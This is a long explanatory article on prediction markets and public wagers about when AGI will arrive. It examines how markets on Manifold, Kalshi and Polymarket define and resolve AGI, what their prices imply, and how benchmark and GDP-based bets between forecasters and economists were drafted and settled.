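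Manifold's series "Will we get AGI before 20XX?" has a separate yes-or-no market for each year. *Will we get AGI before 2027?* describes AGI as AI that can, in theory, perform any intellectual task that a human can. It resolves to yes if such a system is "created and publicly announced" before 2027, so a secret AGI or a false announcement would not count. By early 2026, 309 people had traded Ṁ230,000 on it. *Will we get AGI before 2028?* uses the same wording, and 305 people have traded Ṁ150,000 on it.

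One trader pointed out that this description doesn't specify whether AI has to match the average person or the best person at each task. The same trader thought OpenAI's o3 model would beat a 16-year-old at essays and mathematics contests but would take much longer to finish a Pokémon game. An account that describes itself as three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 trading on their own argued for "no". As evidence, it said the copies lose their working memory whenever it fills up and have to reconstruct it from notes.

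The creator of the series deleted their account, and in November 2025 a moderator tied the series to another Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* Daniel Reeves created that market and also runs the large one on the Kapor–Kurzweil bet. His test for AGI is the drop-in remote worker, an AI that an employer could use in place of a person hired to work remotely. Reeves took the idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

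In April 2025 Reeves suggested that AGI will have arrived when anyone hiring a remote worker prefers an AI, leaving aside legal, ethical and public-relations reasons to choose a person. By this standard, the only people who do better work than the AI are rare and very expensive, and the only people who charge less are barely literate. An AI that is slower than a person might still count if it is much cheaper, but not if it is more expensive.

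Reeves doesn't require the AI to pass a Turing test, because an AI could fail by refusing to lie. Passing wouldn't be enough either, since an AI might converse coherently for a few hours but be unable to plan over weeks or months. The company that develops the system doesn't have to release it to the public, but Reeves won't take the company's word for what it can do. "We won't just believe Sam Altman or whoever," he wrote, referring to OpenAI's chief executive.

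People began trading before Reeves had finished this definition. He warned them in capital letters to wait, but by about April 2025, 40 people had traded Ṁ7,218. He was still choosing between "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso", three levels of performance from a Google DeepMind paper. This small market now affects every market in the yearly series, because each one resolves to no if Reeves's market hasn't resolved to yes for that year or an earlier one.

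### Contracts on whether a company announces AGI

Kalshi's contract on any company requires an official statement that the company has "achieved", "attained", "reached" or "developed" AGI. According to Solflare, any public company can qualify, and so can a private company if at least two of the listed news sources have covered its finances or profile. Kalshi can confirm the announcement through the company itself, its filings with the US securities regulator or any of 19 news organisations.

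The bar is low enough that a start-up that two newspapers have profiled could settle the contract by falsely claiming to have AGI. But a company that announced "superintelligence" without using the term AGI might not qualify, even though superintelligence usually means something more capable.

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI is much shorter. Its listing on Solflare names OpenAI as the only source and doesn't define an announcement. Polymarket's contract for 2026 also accepts an announcement from "an official representative of the company". Its main source is official information from OpenAI, but it also uses a consensus of credible reporting.

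Two websites that track prediction markets disagree about how clear Polymarket's rules are. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) gave them a C, partly because they don't specify what happens if the sources conflict. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* rated the risk of a problem as low. ClearMarket's grade seems more accurate. If Altman said on a podcast that his company had built AGI, and its press office then explained that he was speaking loosely, newspapers might report an announcement that OpenAI denied having made.

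Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* accepted a claim by OpenAI or a top executive, with Altman given as an example, so a podcast remark would have been more likely to count there.

### How one event can lead to different results

The table applies these rules to four invented events. It assumes that each happens before the relevant deadline and that Reeves keeps his remote-worker test.

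| Event | Reeves's market | Yearly series | Kalshi on any company | Kalshi and Polymarket on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI, but employers still prefer people for most remote jobs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google announces AGI, and employers prefer its AI for almost all remote jobs | Yes | Probably yes | Yes | No |
| A company launches an "AGI-level" AI that employers prefer for almost all remote jobs | Yes | Probably yes | No | No |
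| A company uses an equally capable AI internally and tells nobody | Yes, if convincing evidence comes out | No | No | No |

All four cases might or might not count in "AGI When?", because it depends on whether the AI can pass for a person. A trader on Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* quotes a rule that allows a system used only inside a company, so the secret AI would count there, although someone outside the company would still have to find out about it.

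The Google example is realistic, since The Information reported in late 2025 that two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop AGI first. A contract on OpenAI alone would not cover that outcome.

### Why a company might wait or hurry

A trader on Manifold's 2025 market cited reports that OpenAI could not declare AGI until it had made $100 billion in profits, a condition of its agreement with Microsoft. The two companies had ended their AGI agreement by spring 2026, according to Value the Markets' *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*, so the condition no longer applies.

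A company might still delay announcing AGI because the announcement could attract regulators and start a public argument about definitions, which the company might lose. It might also want to hide its progress from competitors. But announcing early could help it raise money or get ahead of a rival that was about to make the same claim. Because there is no agreed test for AGI, a company with a very capable model could choose when to announce largely for commercial reasons.

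The company's staff would know about the announcement before most traders. Kalshi bars anyone with important non-public information from trading on its contract about any company, and The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. A sudden rise in the price of an OpenAI contract might therefore reflect a leaked press release rather than new information about the technology.

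### What the prices show

None of the dated prices below is later than June 2026, so they don't reflect GPT-6 Astra or that autumn's mathematical results.

| Market | Deadline | Price | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, yearly series | Before 2027 | 3% | Early 2026 or later |
| Manifold, yearly series | Before 2028 | 15% | November 2025 or later |
| Kalshi on OpenAI | Before 2027 | 15% | April 2026 |
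| Kalshi on OpenAI | Before 2028 | 26% | April 2026 |
| Kalshi on OpenAI | Before 2030 | 44% | April 2026 |
| Polymarket on OpenAI | End of 2026 | 12% | 3 June 2026 |
| Kalshi on any company | Before 2029 | 64% | June 2026 |
| Kalshi on any company | Before 2030 | 71% | June 2026 |
| Kalshi on any company | Before 2031 | 73% | June 2026 |

Real-money traders thought OpenAI had a 12–15% chance of announcing AGI by the end of 2026, while Manifold traders thought there was only a 3% chance that any company would both create and announce it. If both prices are about right, an OpenAI announcement would probably have been premature. That is a reasonable view, but the prices come from different groups of traders, and Polymarket traders bet very little money on the question.

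Polymarket's contract had attracted 504 traders and $78,000 of trading by June 2026, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. By comparison, people had traded $1.82 million on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of that month. In one 24-hour period in May, Orrery recorded $10 of trading in the AGI contract, and the price rose by half a percentage point.

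Such a thin market can stay mispriced because correcting it earns so little. In June, a trader who thought the true chance was 3% could have bought No shares at about 88 cents and expected to get back 97 cents per share, a return of about 10% in seven months. But Struct put the contract's liquidity, the amount available to trade against, at $9,139, so the expected profit on the whole amount would have been under $1,000.

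Play-money markets have the same weakness. In Manifold's market on whether OpenAI would claim AGI in 2025, a single Ṁ500 trade pushed the price from 23% to 15%. Manifold gives new users Ṁ1,000, so a newcomer could have made that trade with half their starting balance.

Kalshi's prices put the chance that any company will announce AGI at 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. The last increase is oddly small. The prices seem to imply that if no company has announced AGI by the end of 2029, there is only a 7% chance that one will in 2030 (2/29). Few people who put 64% on an announcement before 2029 would think that. Thin trading in the later contracts and the cost of locking up money for longer are more likely explanations.

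These prices are also easy to misquote. The 64% price was for a contract that any well-known company could settle by issuing a press release claiming it had achieved AGI, so a headline such as "markets give AGI a 64% chance by 2029" would be wrong.

### Why "AGI When?" shows a late year

Manifold displays a single "expected" year at the top of "AGI When?" and has used the market for a large countdown clock on its AI page. In spring 2025 a trader noticed that the market showed 2031 even though the prices for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median at 2029 or earlier. Another trader explained that the site shows an average, with each year weighted by its probability.

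As with the Metaculus forecasts, distant years make the average later than the median. Suppose traders spread that 62% evenly over 2025 to 2029, and the other 38% has an average date of mid-2037. The overall average is then 2031, but the cumulative probability reaches 49.6% at the end of 2028, so the median falls at the start of 2029, two years before the displayed year. To find the median, a reader has to add the yearly prices until they reach 50%.

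The last option, 2049, distorts the average in the other direction because traders treat it as "2049 or later". Someone who expects AGI in 2090, or never, has to buy the same shares as someone who expects it in 2049. If that option has 10% of the probability and the average date it represents is 2079, the displayed year is three years too early. Even Reeves, who had bet heavily on AGI arriving after 2025, worried that he would lose everything if it came in 2051, until other traders told him how the option worked.

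The Information reported in late 2025 that Manifold traders thought it was "a coin flip" whether AGI would arrive before or after 2036. The claim probably comes from mistakenly reading the displayed average as a median. The median could be much earlier. For example, if half of the probability has an average date of 2028 and the other half has an average date of 2044, the overall average is 2036, but the median could be around 2030.

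The year displayed on Manifold has also moved a lot. It was 2032 in about autumn 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, when recorded trading had reached Ṁ970,000. By May, after only about Ṁ10,000 more in trading, it was 2034. Two readings from March 2026 were 2036 and 2038.

Some of this movement may reflect real changes of mind, but a few trades can have a large effect. In an early comment, a trader complained that the market gave 2043 three times the probability of 2042 or 2044, which made no sense as a forecast. While the trader was writing, 2043 jumped to 13%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from 2031 to 2043 makes the average date 1.2 years later.

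The most extreme reading was 2046, probably from some time between May 2025 and February 2026. No trader explained it in the comments. An average that late means traders put at most about 15% on AGI arriving by the end of 2029, even if all the rest was on the last option. Yet in November 2025, traders in Reeves's market gave Kurzweil a 52% chance of winning his bet by the same date, on a very similar test. So the 2046 reading was more likely a temporary distortion than a forecast many traders believed.

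Traders on the yearly series also debated why the price of AGI before 2027 had fallen. One blamed fading excitement about o3 and disappointment with later models, but noticed that the price had dropped before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Another thought traders had realised that moderators would now decide the outcome and would be more conservative than the missing creator. The timing supports the second explanation, because someone had mentioned the deleted account in a comment on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* in about March. If so, the price fell because of a change in who would judge AGI, and traders may not have changed their minds about AI.

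## Bets settled by benchmarks or economic statistics

People who disagree about AGI can bet on a published number, such as a test score or a country's economic output, instead of relying on a judge. Anyone can look up the number, which leaves little to argue about. But the number is only a stand-in for AGI. An AI can score 90% on a test and still be unable to do an office job, and an economy can boom or collapse for reasons unrelated to AI.

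### Seven milestones

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put a chance of more than 30% on AI reaching "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven events would happen by a deadline. Takers could choose the start of 2026 at even odds, or the start of 2030 at 3:1 in the pair's favour.

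| Event | Had it happened by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|
| AI scores above 80% in every subject of the multiple-choice test MMLU | Unclear, because of the errors in MMLU's answer key |
| A lab uses more than 10³⁰ calculations, or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices, to train one model | Unclear; companies rarely publish these figures |
| AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Yes, in 2024 |
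| AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level programming problems in APPS at the first attempt | Unclear; companies had moved on to other tests |
| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, in July 2025 |
| A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | Not shown |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not shown |

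Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 deadline, which made sense only if he thought the chance of at least two events was above 75%.

One reader objected that these odds did not test the post's claim. The reader argued that someone could put 30% on dangerous AI and 60% on two of the milestones, agree with the post completely and still be right to refuse the 2030 bet. Barnett replied that all seven events should be easy for an AI anywhere near AGI, and so should be far more likely than AGI. The post's author, who had by then retracted it, disagreed about the dishes and driving milestones. The author thought an AI could become dangerous by being extraordinarily good at software engineering, while understanding the physical world little better than the models of 2022.

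Both men conceded long before either deadline. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning in mid-2022, after a Google model called Minerva scored about 50% on MATH. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu followed in December. When Barnett conceded, nobody had clearly shown that any of the events had happened. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in every subject. One reader thought a British plan for a £900 million supercomputer would meet the training condition. Barnett explained that a lab would need to spend the billion dollars on a single training run, and said he did not look forward to "years of people declaring victory early".

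Barnett and Besiroglu would probably have lost the 2026 bet anyway. Google reported 91% on MATH in May 2024 with a version of Gemini specialised for mathematics, and both Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores at the 2025 Olympiad. But the terms exclude results from models that trained on the test questions, and the MATH problems had been online for years. One reader cited a study in which models did worse on altered versions of the problems, as they would if they had memorised the originals. Another replied that changing the numbers in a problem can also make it harder for people, and that the researchers had not tested people for comparison. If a judge had thrown out the MATH result, the Olympiad would have been the only event that clearly happened in time, and Barnett and Besiroglu could have claimed victory. When Barnett conceded, he said that if he did win, it would probably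 be on a technicality.

In his retrospective, Barnett mostly blames the choice of tests. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. When he downloaded it, he estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only routine calculation. The previous best score of 6.9% had also made MATH look difficult, but it came from GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. The APPS tests sometimes accepted programs that were wrong. On the training condition, he had not extended the existing trend. Computing power for the largest models was doubling every six months, and another three and a half years at that rate would have made him lose. He also realised that 100,000 miles is much less than most people drive in a lifetime. The dishwashing robot was the only item he still thought he had judged correctly.

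One reader thought Barnett was too hard on himself about MMLU. Barnett had pointed out that random guessing scores 25%. But untrained people score only about 35%, and GPT-3 had scored about 45%, so 80% was still a long way off in 2022.

Another reader argued that Barnett, having lost, should now accept that AGI might arrive between 2025 and 2029. He refused, because he had always seen "a huge gap" between good benchmark scores and a changed economy. He and Besiroglu had chosen benchmarks because people who expect a sudden leap to superintelligence and people who expect gradual progress both think high scores will come first. This made the bet acceptable to more people but also meant that either side could lose without being wrong about AGI. Still, over about two years, Barnett moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from around 2070 to 2047.

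### Bryan Caplan's economics exams

Testing AI on unpublished exams avoids the problem of memorised questions. In January 2023 Barnett and Caplan made a bet on such exams, with Barnett taking the short-timeline side. Caplan had given ChatGPT a D on his latest labour economics midterm, and he thought at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver.

Under the terms in *AI Bet!*, an AI of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A- on at least five. Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace an unfair exam with an earlier one. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

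Caplan had expected a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. Within three months, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. That was an A, and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He at first suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on his blog post about the exam, but friends assured him it had not. Barnett had marked GPT-4's answers to the same exam himself and also given it an A, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, but he was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win him the bet.

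That autumn Caplan wrote a new exam for a different course, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the questions. Caplan reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, far above the 50 needed for an A.

Caplan did not concede after the first A, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck and inflation was reducing the value of what he would owe. In February 2025, Manifold traders gave him a 7% chance. He will almost certainly lose, though the official test may not take place until January 2029.

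An A on the labour economics exam required only 60 out of 100, and GPT-4 got one despite scoring 3 out of 10 on a basic question about supply and demand. One reader of the original bet argued that the skills AI shows in school overlap very little with those people need at work. GPT-4's results support that argument, because although it could pass the exams in 2023, nobody could have used it to replace an economist.

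### A "normal" economy until 2029

Most people want to know whether AI will change their lives, and economic statistics come closer to measuring that than benchmarks do. In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not "meaningfully disrupt the economy in the next three years". He listed 17 conditions and said he would lose if any of them was false on 14 February 2029. The table shows the most important conditions and the chance that Manifold traders gave each one in April 2026 on *Will the US economy still be "normal" in each of the following*.

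| What deBoer needs on 14 February 2029 | Chance of it |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Labour productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over the three years | 78% |
| The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Employment in professional and business services has fallen by no more than 35% | 87% |
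| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by no more than 45% | 85% |
| The median real wage in computer and mathematical jobs has fallen by no more than 60% | 92% |
| No single occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |

The other conditions cover inflation, company profits, the largest companies' share of the stock market, the wage advantage of graduates, how many adults are in the labour force, and inequality.

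Most of the limits are extremely wide. The economy could grow by 10% a year for three years without breaking the 35% limit on GDP growth. The productivity limit is much tighter. If people work about the same number of hours, GDP can rise by only about 20% before productivity breaks its limit, so the GDP limit would rarely matter.

The condition on single occupations is the weak one because deBoer could lose over a tiny category, as his readers pointed out. He did not specify which categories he meant, and Manifold traders disagreed about whether he had in mind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) few broad groups or its hundreds of narrow occupations. A broad group is very unlikely to lose half its jobs in three years, but one trader thought interpreters and translators, a narrow occupation, were already very vulnerable to AI.

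Reclassifying jobs can also change a category's size when nobody is hired or fired. A trader noted that the BLS had expected healthcare support jobs to grow by 23% between 2014 and 2024, but they grew by 88%. Much of the difference probably came from the government moving personal care aides into that group in 2018. A similar change could halve another category, and deBoer's offer has no rule for it.

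In late February 2026, traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning on his original terms. If the 17 conditions were independent, the April prices would give him only about an 8% chance. If every other failure happened only when an occupation also lost half its jobs, he would have a 71% chance. Traders therefore assumed that most of the conditions would fail together, in a single upheaval. The prices also suggest that the condition on single occupations accounted for most of his risk of losing, though they come from two small markets about two months apart. Kling, an economist who discussed the offer on his blog, excluded that condition and still gave deBoer only about a 60% chance. He expected many or all of the limits to be exceeded within six to eight years.

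Alexander wanted more time because his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and he thought effects this large might take a few more years. "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game," he wrote, as Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) reports.

The same limits would be easier to breach over ten years. GDP would need to grow by only a little over 3% a year to finish 35% higher, which the US managed in the 1990s. The S&P 500 rose by more than 225% in the ten years before deBoer made his offer. A good but unexceptional decade could therefore win the bet for Alexander, and deBoer would need to change most of the limits before accepting.

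### Drafting a bet on explosive growth

The August 2026 bet between MacAskill's side and Moll's side has one condition instead of 17. MacAskill's side needs a 15% rise in GDP per person to win, and the parties spent most of their drafting effort on how to measure that rise. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) called the bet "high-stakes". It consists of three separate bets at the same odds. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

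An invented example shows why they measure it from the earlier peak rather than from the same quarter a year before.

| Quarter | GDP per person | Change from a year earlier | Change from the earlier peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2029 | 100 | | |
| Spring 2030, in a deep recession | 85 | −15% | −15% |
| Spring 2031, after recovery | 100 | +18% | 0% |
| Spring 2032, in a boom | 116 | +16% | +16% |

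Under a simple year-on-year test, MacAskill's side would win in spring 2031, when people were no richer than two years earlier. Under the peak rule, it would not win until 2032. The peak rule never makes winning easier, because the earlier peak is always at least as high as the figure from exactly a year before.

The second clause, a single sentence, divides GDP by the number of human beings only, in case official statistics ever count AI systems as part of the population. That may sound far-fetched for 2033, but without the clause, MacAskill's side could lose during the explosion they had predicted. If output doubled and statisticians started counting as many AIs as people, GDP per "person" would stay the same.

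The third problem is that GDP figures change after publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes three estimates for each quarter, about a month apart, and often revises them in later years. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, if the first estimate shows growth of 16%, MacAskill's side wins and keeps the money even if the bureau later cuts the figure to 12%. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties use the third estimate for that quarter, so MacAskill's side could still win two months after a first estimate of 14.8%.

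This wording slightly favours MacAskill's side. "Any BEA release" seems to include later revisions, so if the bureau revised an earlier quarter's growth from 14% to 16% before the bet ended, his side could claim the money. Moll's side could not use a downward revision to undo a settled bet. This would matter only if growth came very close to 15%.

DeBoer's offer needs a rule about which data to use even more than the growth bet does. Every condition must be true on one day in February 2029, but official household income figures for a year usually come out the following September. He doesn't specify whether to wait for those figures or use the latest ones available that day.

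### AGI without the growth

AGI could exist for years before it showed up in any of these statistics. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from then until AI actually does half of them. During the gap, companies have to adopt the technology, adapt it to particular jobs and satisfy regulators. He gives a 50% chance that the gap is under ten years and a 25% chance that it is under three. By comparison, he estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being in use at most jobs.

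These figures explain why Alexander turned down a 2029 deadline. He puts a 25% chance on AGI by 2027. If the gap between AGI arriving and taking over half of knowledge work doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, his estimates imply only about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and the takeover follows within three years. Even then, the takeover could come as late as 2030. DeBoer's limits are lower than half of all knowledge jobs, so Alexander's chance of winning would be somewhat higher than 6%, but he could easily be right about AGI and still lose $5,000.

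MacAskill's side runs the same risk, even with almost five more years. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI does more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. In that case, Moll and Ho would collect $60,000 in early 2034, more than two years after AGI arrived.

AGI might spread much faster than computers did. A firm that bought computers also had to hire people to install them, secure them and train the staff. Alexander points out that an AGI could do all of that work itself from the day the firm signed a contract. He also notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal computer companies at the same stage. He still expects a long gap, mainly because of regulation, which smarter software does not remove.

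Growth could also be slow after AI has spread. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* presents evidence that new ideas are becoming harder to find. To keep GDP per person growing at a constant rate, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years. This is a good argument against expecting human researchers to produce explosive growth. It is a weaker argument about AGI, because doubling in 13 years means adding about 5.5% a year, and a company that could run copies of an AI researcher might add far more. But it suggests that the first few doublings of research effort would produce less growth than people expect.

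GDP could also miss part of what AGI produces. It counts goods and services at their prices, so if an AI gives away legal advice that used to cost $400 an hour, lawyers' measured output may fall while people get more advice than before. Statisticians try to adjust for falling prices, but they have trouble with services that become free.

Some bets allow for growth that official statistics miss. In Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, which runs to the end of 2044, Karnofsky can win if it is "plausible" that world output has multiplied at least fourfold "conceptually, as opposed to officially". This measure is closer to what the two men disagree about, but it relies on Caplan to judge what is plausible.

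Barnett has a bet, running until 2043, that still uses official statistics. He wins if either world output or world energy consumption rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak in a single year. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan agreed to a similar bet with Barnett but kept only the condition on output. The energy condition seems worth including because robots and data centres need energy even if their products are free. It would miss an AI boom that used little extra power, but GDP might still reflect one.

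### Growth without AGI

Although the growth bet's title mentions AI, MacAskill's side wins if GDP per person jumps by 15% for any reason. That happened in 1942, as the US mobilised for war, when real GDP grew by almost 19% and the population by only about 1%. The peak rule would not have excluded that jump, because output had already passed its pre-Depression level. Another mobilisation on that scale by 2033 is unlikely, and peacetime growth has never come close to 15%, so this wording adds little risk for Moll's side.

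DeBoer runs a far greater risk of losing by accident, because an economic collapse could make him lose as easily as a boom could. Some readers complained that unemployment would never reach 18%. Apparently deBoer himself replied under Kling's post that it had reached 15% during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it "genuinely difficult" to set limits that only AI could break. A severe financial crisis could cost him the $5,000 through its effect on unemployment or share prices. So could an AI boom that never produced AGI, if investors bid up the five largest companies until they made up more than 65% of the S&P 500.

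DeBoer could also lose because of AI much weaker than AGI. Translation software might halve the number of translators by 2029 without being able to do any other job. DeBoer would then owe $5,000, even though the change would support his view that AI won't cause large-scale disruption, as one trader complained. The million-job minimum that a reader proposed would solve most of this problem.

The parties to any of these bets could add a clause requiring AI to be the cause of the growth. A similar clause about war production would have been easy to apply in 1942, when everyone knew that was what the factories were doing. The AI clause would be much harder to apply in a year when new data centres, government borrowing and better software all raised output. Economists can argue for decades about what caused a boom, so the parties would need to name someone to decide, and they chose GDP partly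 to avoid needing a judge.

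## Who decides, and how rulings are disputed

Every bet or question on AGI needs someone to compare its wording with what happened. Even the bet on explosive growth names an arbiter in case the official figures are unclear.

| Adjudicator | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panel that both sides accept | Brundage–Marcus bet | The sides can't agree on members, or the members split |
| One named person | Scott Alexander's bet on AI images | The person is biased, or nobody can reach them |
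| A site's staff | Kalshi, Metaculus | Staff follow the wording to a result that is plainly false |
| The question's author | Most Manifold markets | The author disappears, or has a stake in the outcome |
| Outside institution | Loebner Prize, official statistics | It closes, changes its methods or publishes a mistake |
| Vote of token holders | Polymarket | Voters choose the answer they expect to win |

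### Panels, staff and token votes

A panel protects both sides against one eccentric judge. If each of three judges has an 80% chance of reading the terms as the parties meant them, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will get it right about 90% of the time. The benefit is smaller if all three think alike. The choice of judges also matters. The "weak AGI" market on Manifold relied on agreement among unnamed "industry experts", and a trader objected that such people are biased.

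A Kalshi employee decides whether an event meets the rules. This is quick, but Astral Codex Ten's January 2026 *Mantic Monday* describes how it went wrong in a market on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience. Kalshi had promised to use the figure from the first major news source to publish one. The *New York Times* published a figure within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept the first, so traders who had correctly predicted the final audience lost. Kalshi's contract on whether any company will announce AGI also relies partly on news reports, so a hasty report could cause the same problem there.

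An outside institution can make mistakes too. A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, the institute's map falsely showed the town under Russian control. Polymarket resolved the contract to yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the edit "unapproved" and fired a staff member.

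Polymarket sends disputes to people who own a cryptocurrency called UMA. They stake their tokens on an answer, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some to the winners. Each voter therefore tries to guess how the others will vote. The truth is usually the easiest answer for strangers to converge on, and owners also want accurate rulings because their tokens would lose value if people stopped trusting the votes. But a voter who thinks the answer is yes and expects most others to vote no stands to gain by voting no.

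This works badly when the outcome depends on what a word means. Traders bet over $100 million on whether President Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit. When he wore a smart jacket to the Pope's funeral, most news organisations avoided calling it a suit and the voters ruled that it wasn't one. Over the next few months he wore similar clothes and journalists began using the word. The voters then had to choose between following their earlier ruling and following the press, and they switched sides several times before settling on "no". Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI has the same weakness, because it relies partly on how journalists describe what OpenAI said.

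In another case, traders who wanted a market on a minerals deal between the US and Ukraine to resolve yes waited until Polymarket's staff were away, then repeatedly asked for a vote. An employee recommended no with two minutes left, saw that it was too late to change the result, and switched the recommendation to yes. The final vote was 99% yes, although the supposed deal had fallen apart. Astral Codex Ten considers this the only real breakdown among the disputes it describes, and notes that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand. Most of those markets concern events that are much easier to recognise than AGI.

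### The author who left

The most extensive dispute over AGI itself concerns Manifold's yearly series, "Will we get AGI before 20XX?" Its creator, a user called RemNi, wrote a description of AGI that included the abilities to "learn quickly, and learn from experience". When a trader asked how RemNi was tracking AGI, RemNi replied that no list of criteria had seemed right yet. RemNi planned to follow the general consensus and to write a list if nobody else's would do, but deleted the account without adding one.

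Daniel Reeves, a Manifold moderator, told traders about the deletion around mid-March 2025, judging by the age of his comment in an April copy of the page. He suggested the series copy "AGI When?", which uses a long Turing test. The replies were mostly hostile. One trader had bet on the series because it did not seem to rely on such a test. Another expected judges to fill the test with trick questions that many people would fail.

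Another trader asked why anyone should change clear criteria just because the author had left. Reeves answered that nobody wanted to change them, only to define phrases like "learns quickly" more precisely. He agreed that the description was clear enough to show that AGI had not arrived yet, but not to show when it would.

The main alternative was the drop-in remote worker. A trader called Dulaman objected that this was a weaker test than RemNi's, because an AI might replace a programmer without being able to learn from experience. DavidHiggs replied that an AI able to do most remote jobs would very likely need to keep learning, then admitted to not having read the Leopold Aschenbrenner essay that the idea came from. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* quotes a passage from Aschenbrenner imagining an agent that "is onboarded like a new human hire" and works alone on projects for weeks. That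 suggests considerable learning on the job, so DavidHiggs was probably right, but the passage doesn't require the AI to learn quickly.

Annulling the markets would have avoided the choice. A trader opposed this because Manifold would then take back profits people had made years earlier.

Reeves disclosed that he was "betting heavily on NO" and expected the remote-worker test to be harder to pass, which would help his bet. He said this gave him an "ironic bias" towards the Turing test, since nobody could accuse him of favouring himself if he chose it. But he thought most traders would dislike the Turing test. He offered his own market on the year of AGI, which uses the remote-worker test, as an honest attempt at a definition.

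On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, tied the series to Reeves's market. If that market resolves to no, the series will too, but if it resolves to yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty" before deciding. A bet on yes in the series therefore wins only if both rulings are yes. If AGI arrived and each ruling had an independent 80% chance of being yes, the series would resolve to yes 64% of the time.

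The rule also gave new importance to an old argument about Reeves betting in his own market while he was still writing its definition. A trader called Primer proposed on Manifold that he draft the criteria in a temporary market, annul it and start again, perhaps with somebody else in charge. Reeves thought this would be worse, because anyone who disliked the draft could wait. He wrote that he creates markets mostly so that he can bet in them, and that an honest author who explains a conflict of interest is better than a neutral one with vague criteria. He promised to let someone else make the final decision "if needed", which he would judge himself, but one trader still sold a Ṁ5 position.

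An earlier copy of the market on Manifold made a long, adversarial Turing test "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for AGI. After Primer and others objected, Reeves dropped the requirement. The new definition is more sensible, but it is also easier to meet, which hurt anyone who had already relied on the difficulty of the Turing test to bet on a late year.

None of this had much effect on the 2025 deadline. On 1 November 2025 the 341 traders in that market put the chance of AGI by the end of the year at 1.1%, so they expected it to resolve no under any of the definitions. Manifold did not rule that AGI had arrived in 2025. That ruling would also have settled the market for the next deadline, which was still open in 2026. The choice of definition will matter more in later years, when an AI might do most remote jobs but fail a Turing test, or the reverse.

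### What counts as a hint

A second Manifold author deleted their account and left behind a much larger market, *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI*, with a deadline of the end of 2025. By July 2025, about 1,800 people had traded on it, and the price was 19%. The market used OpenAI's own definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

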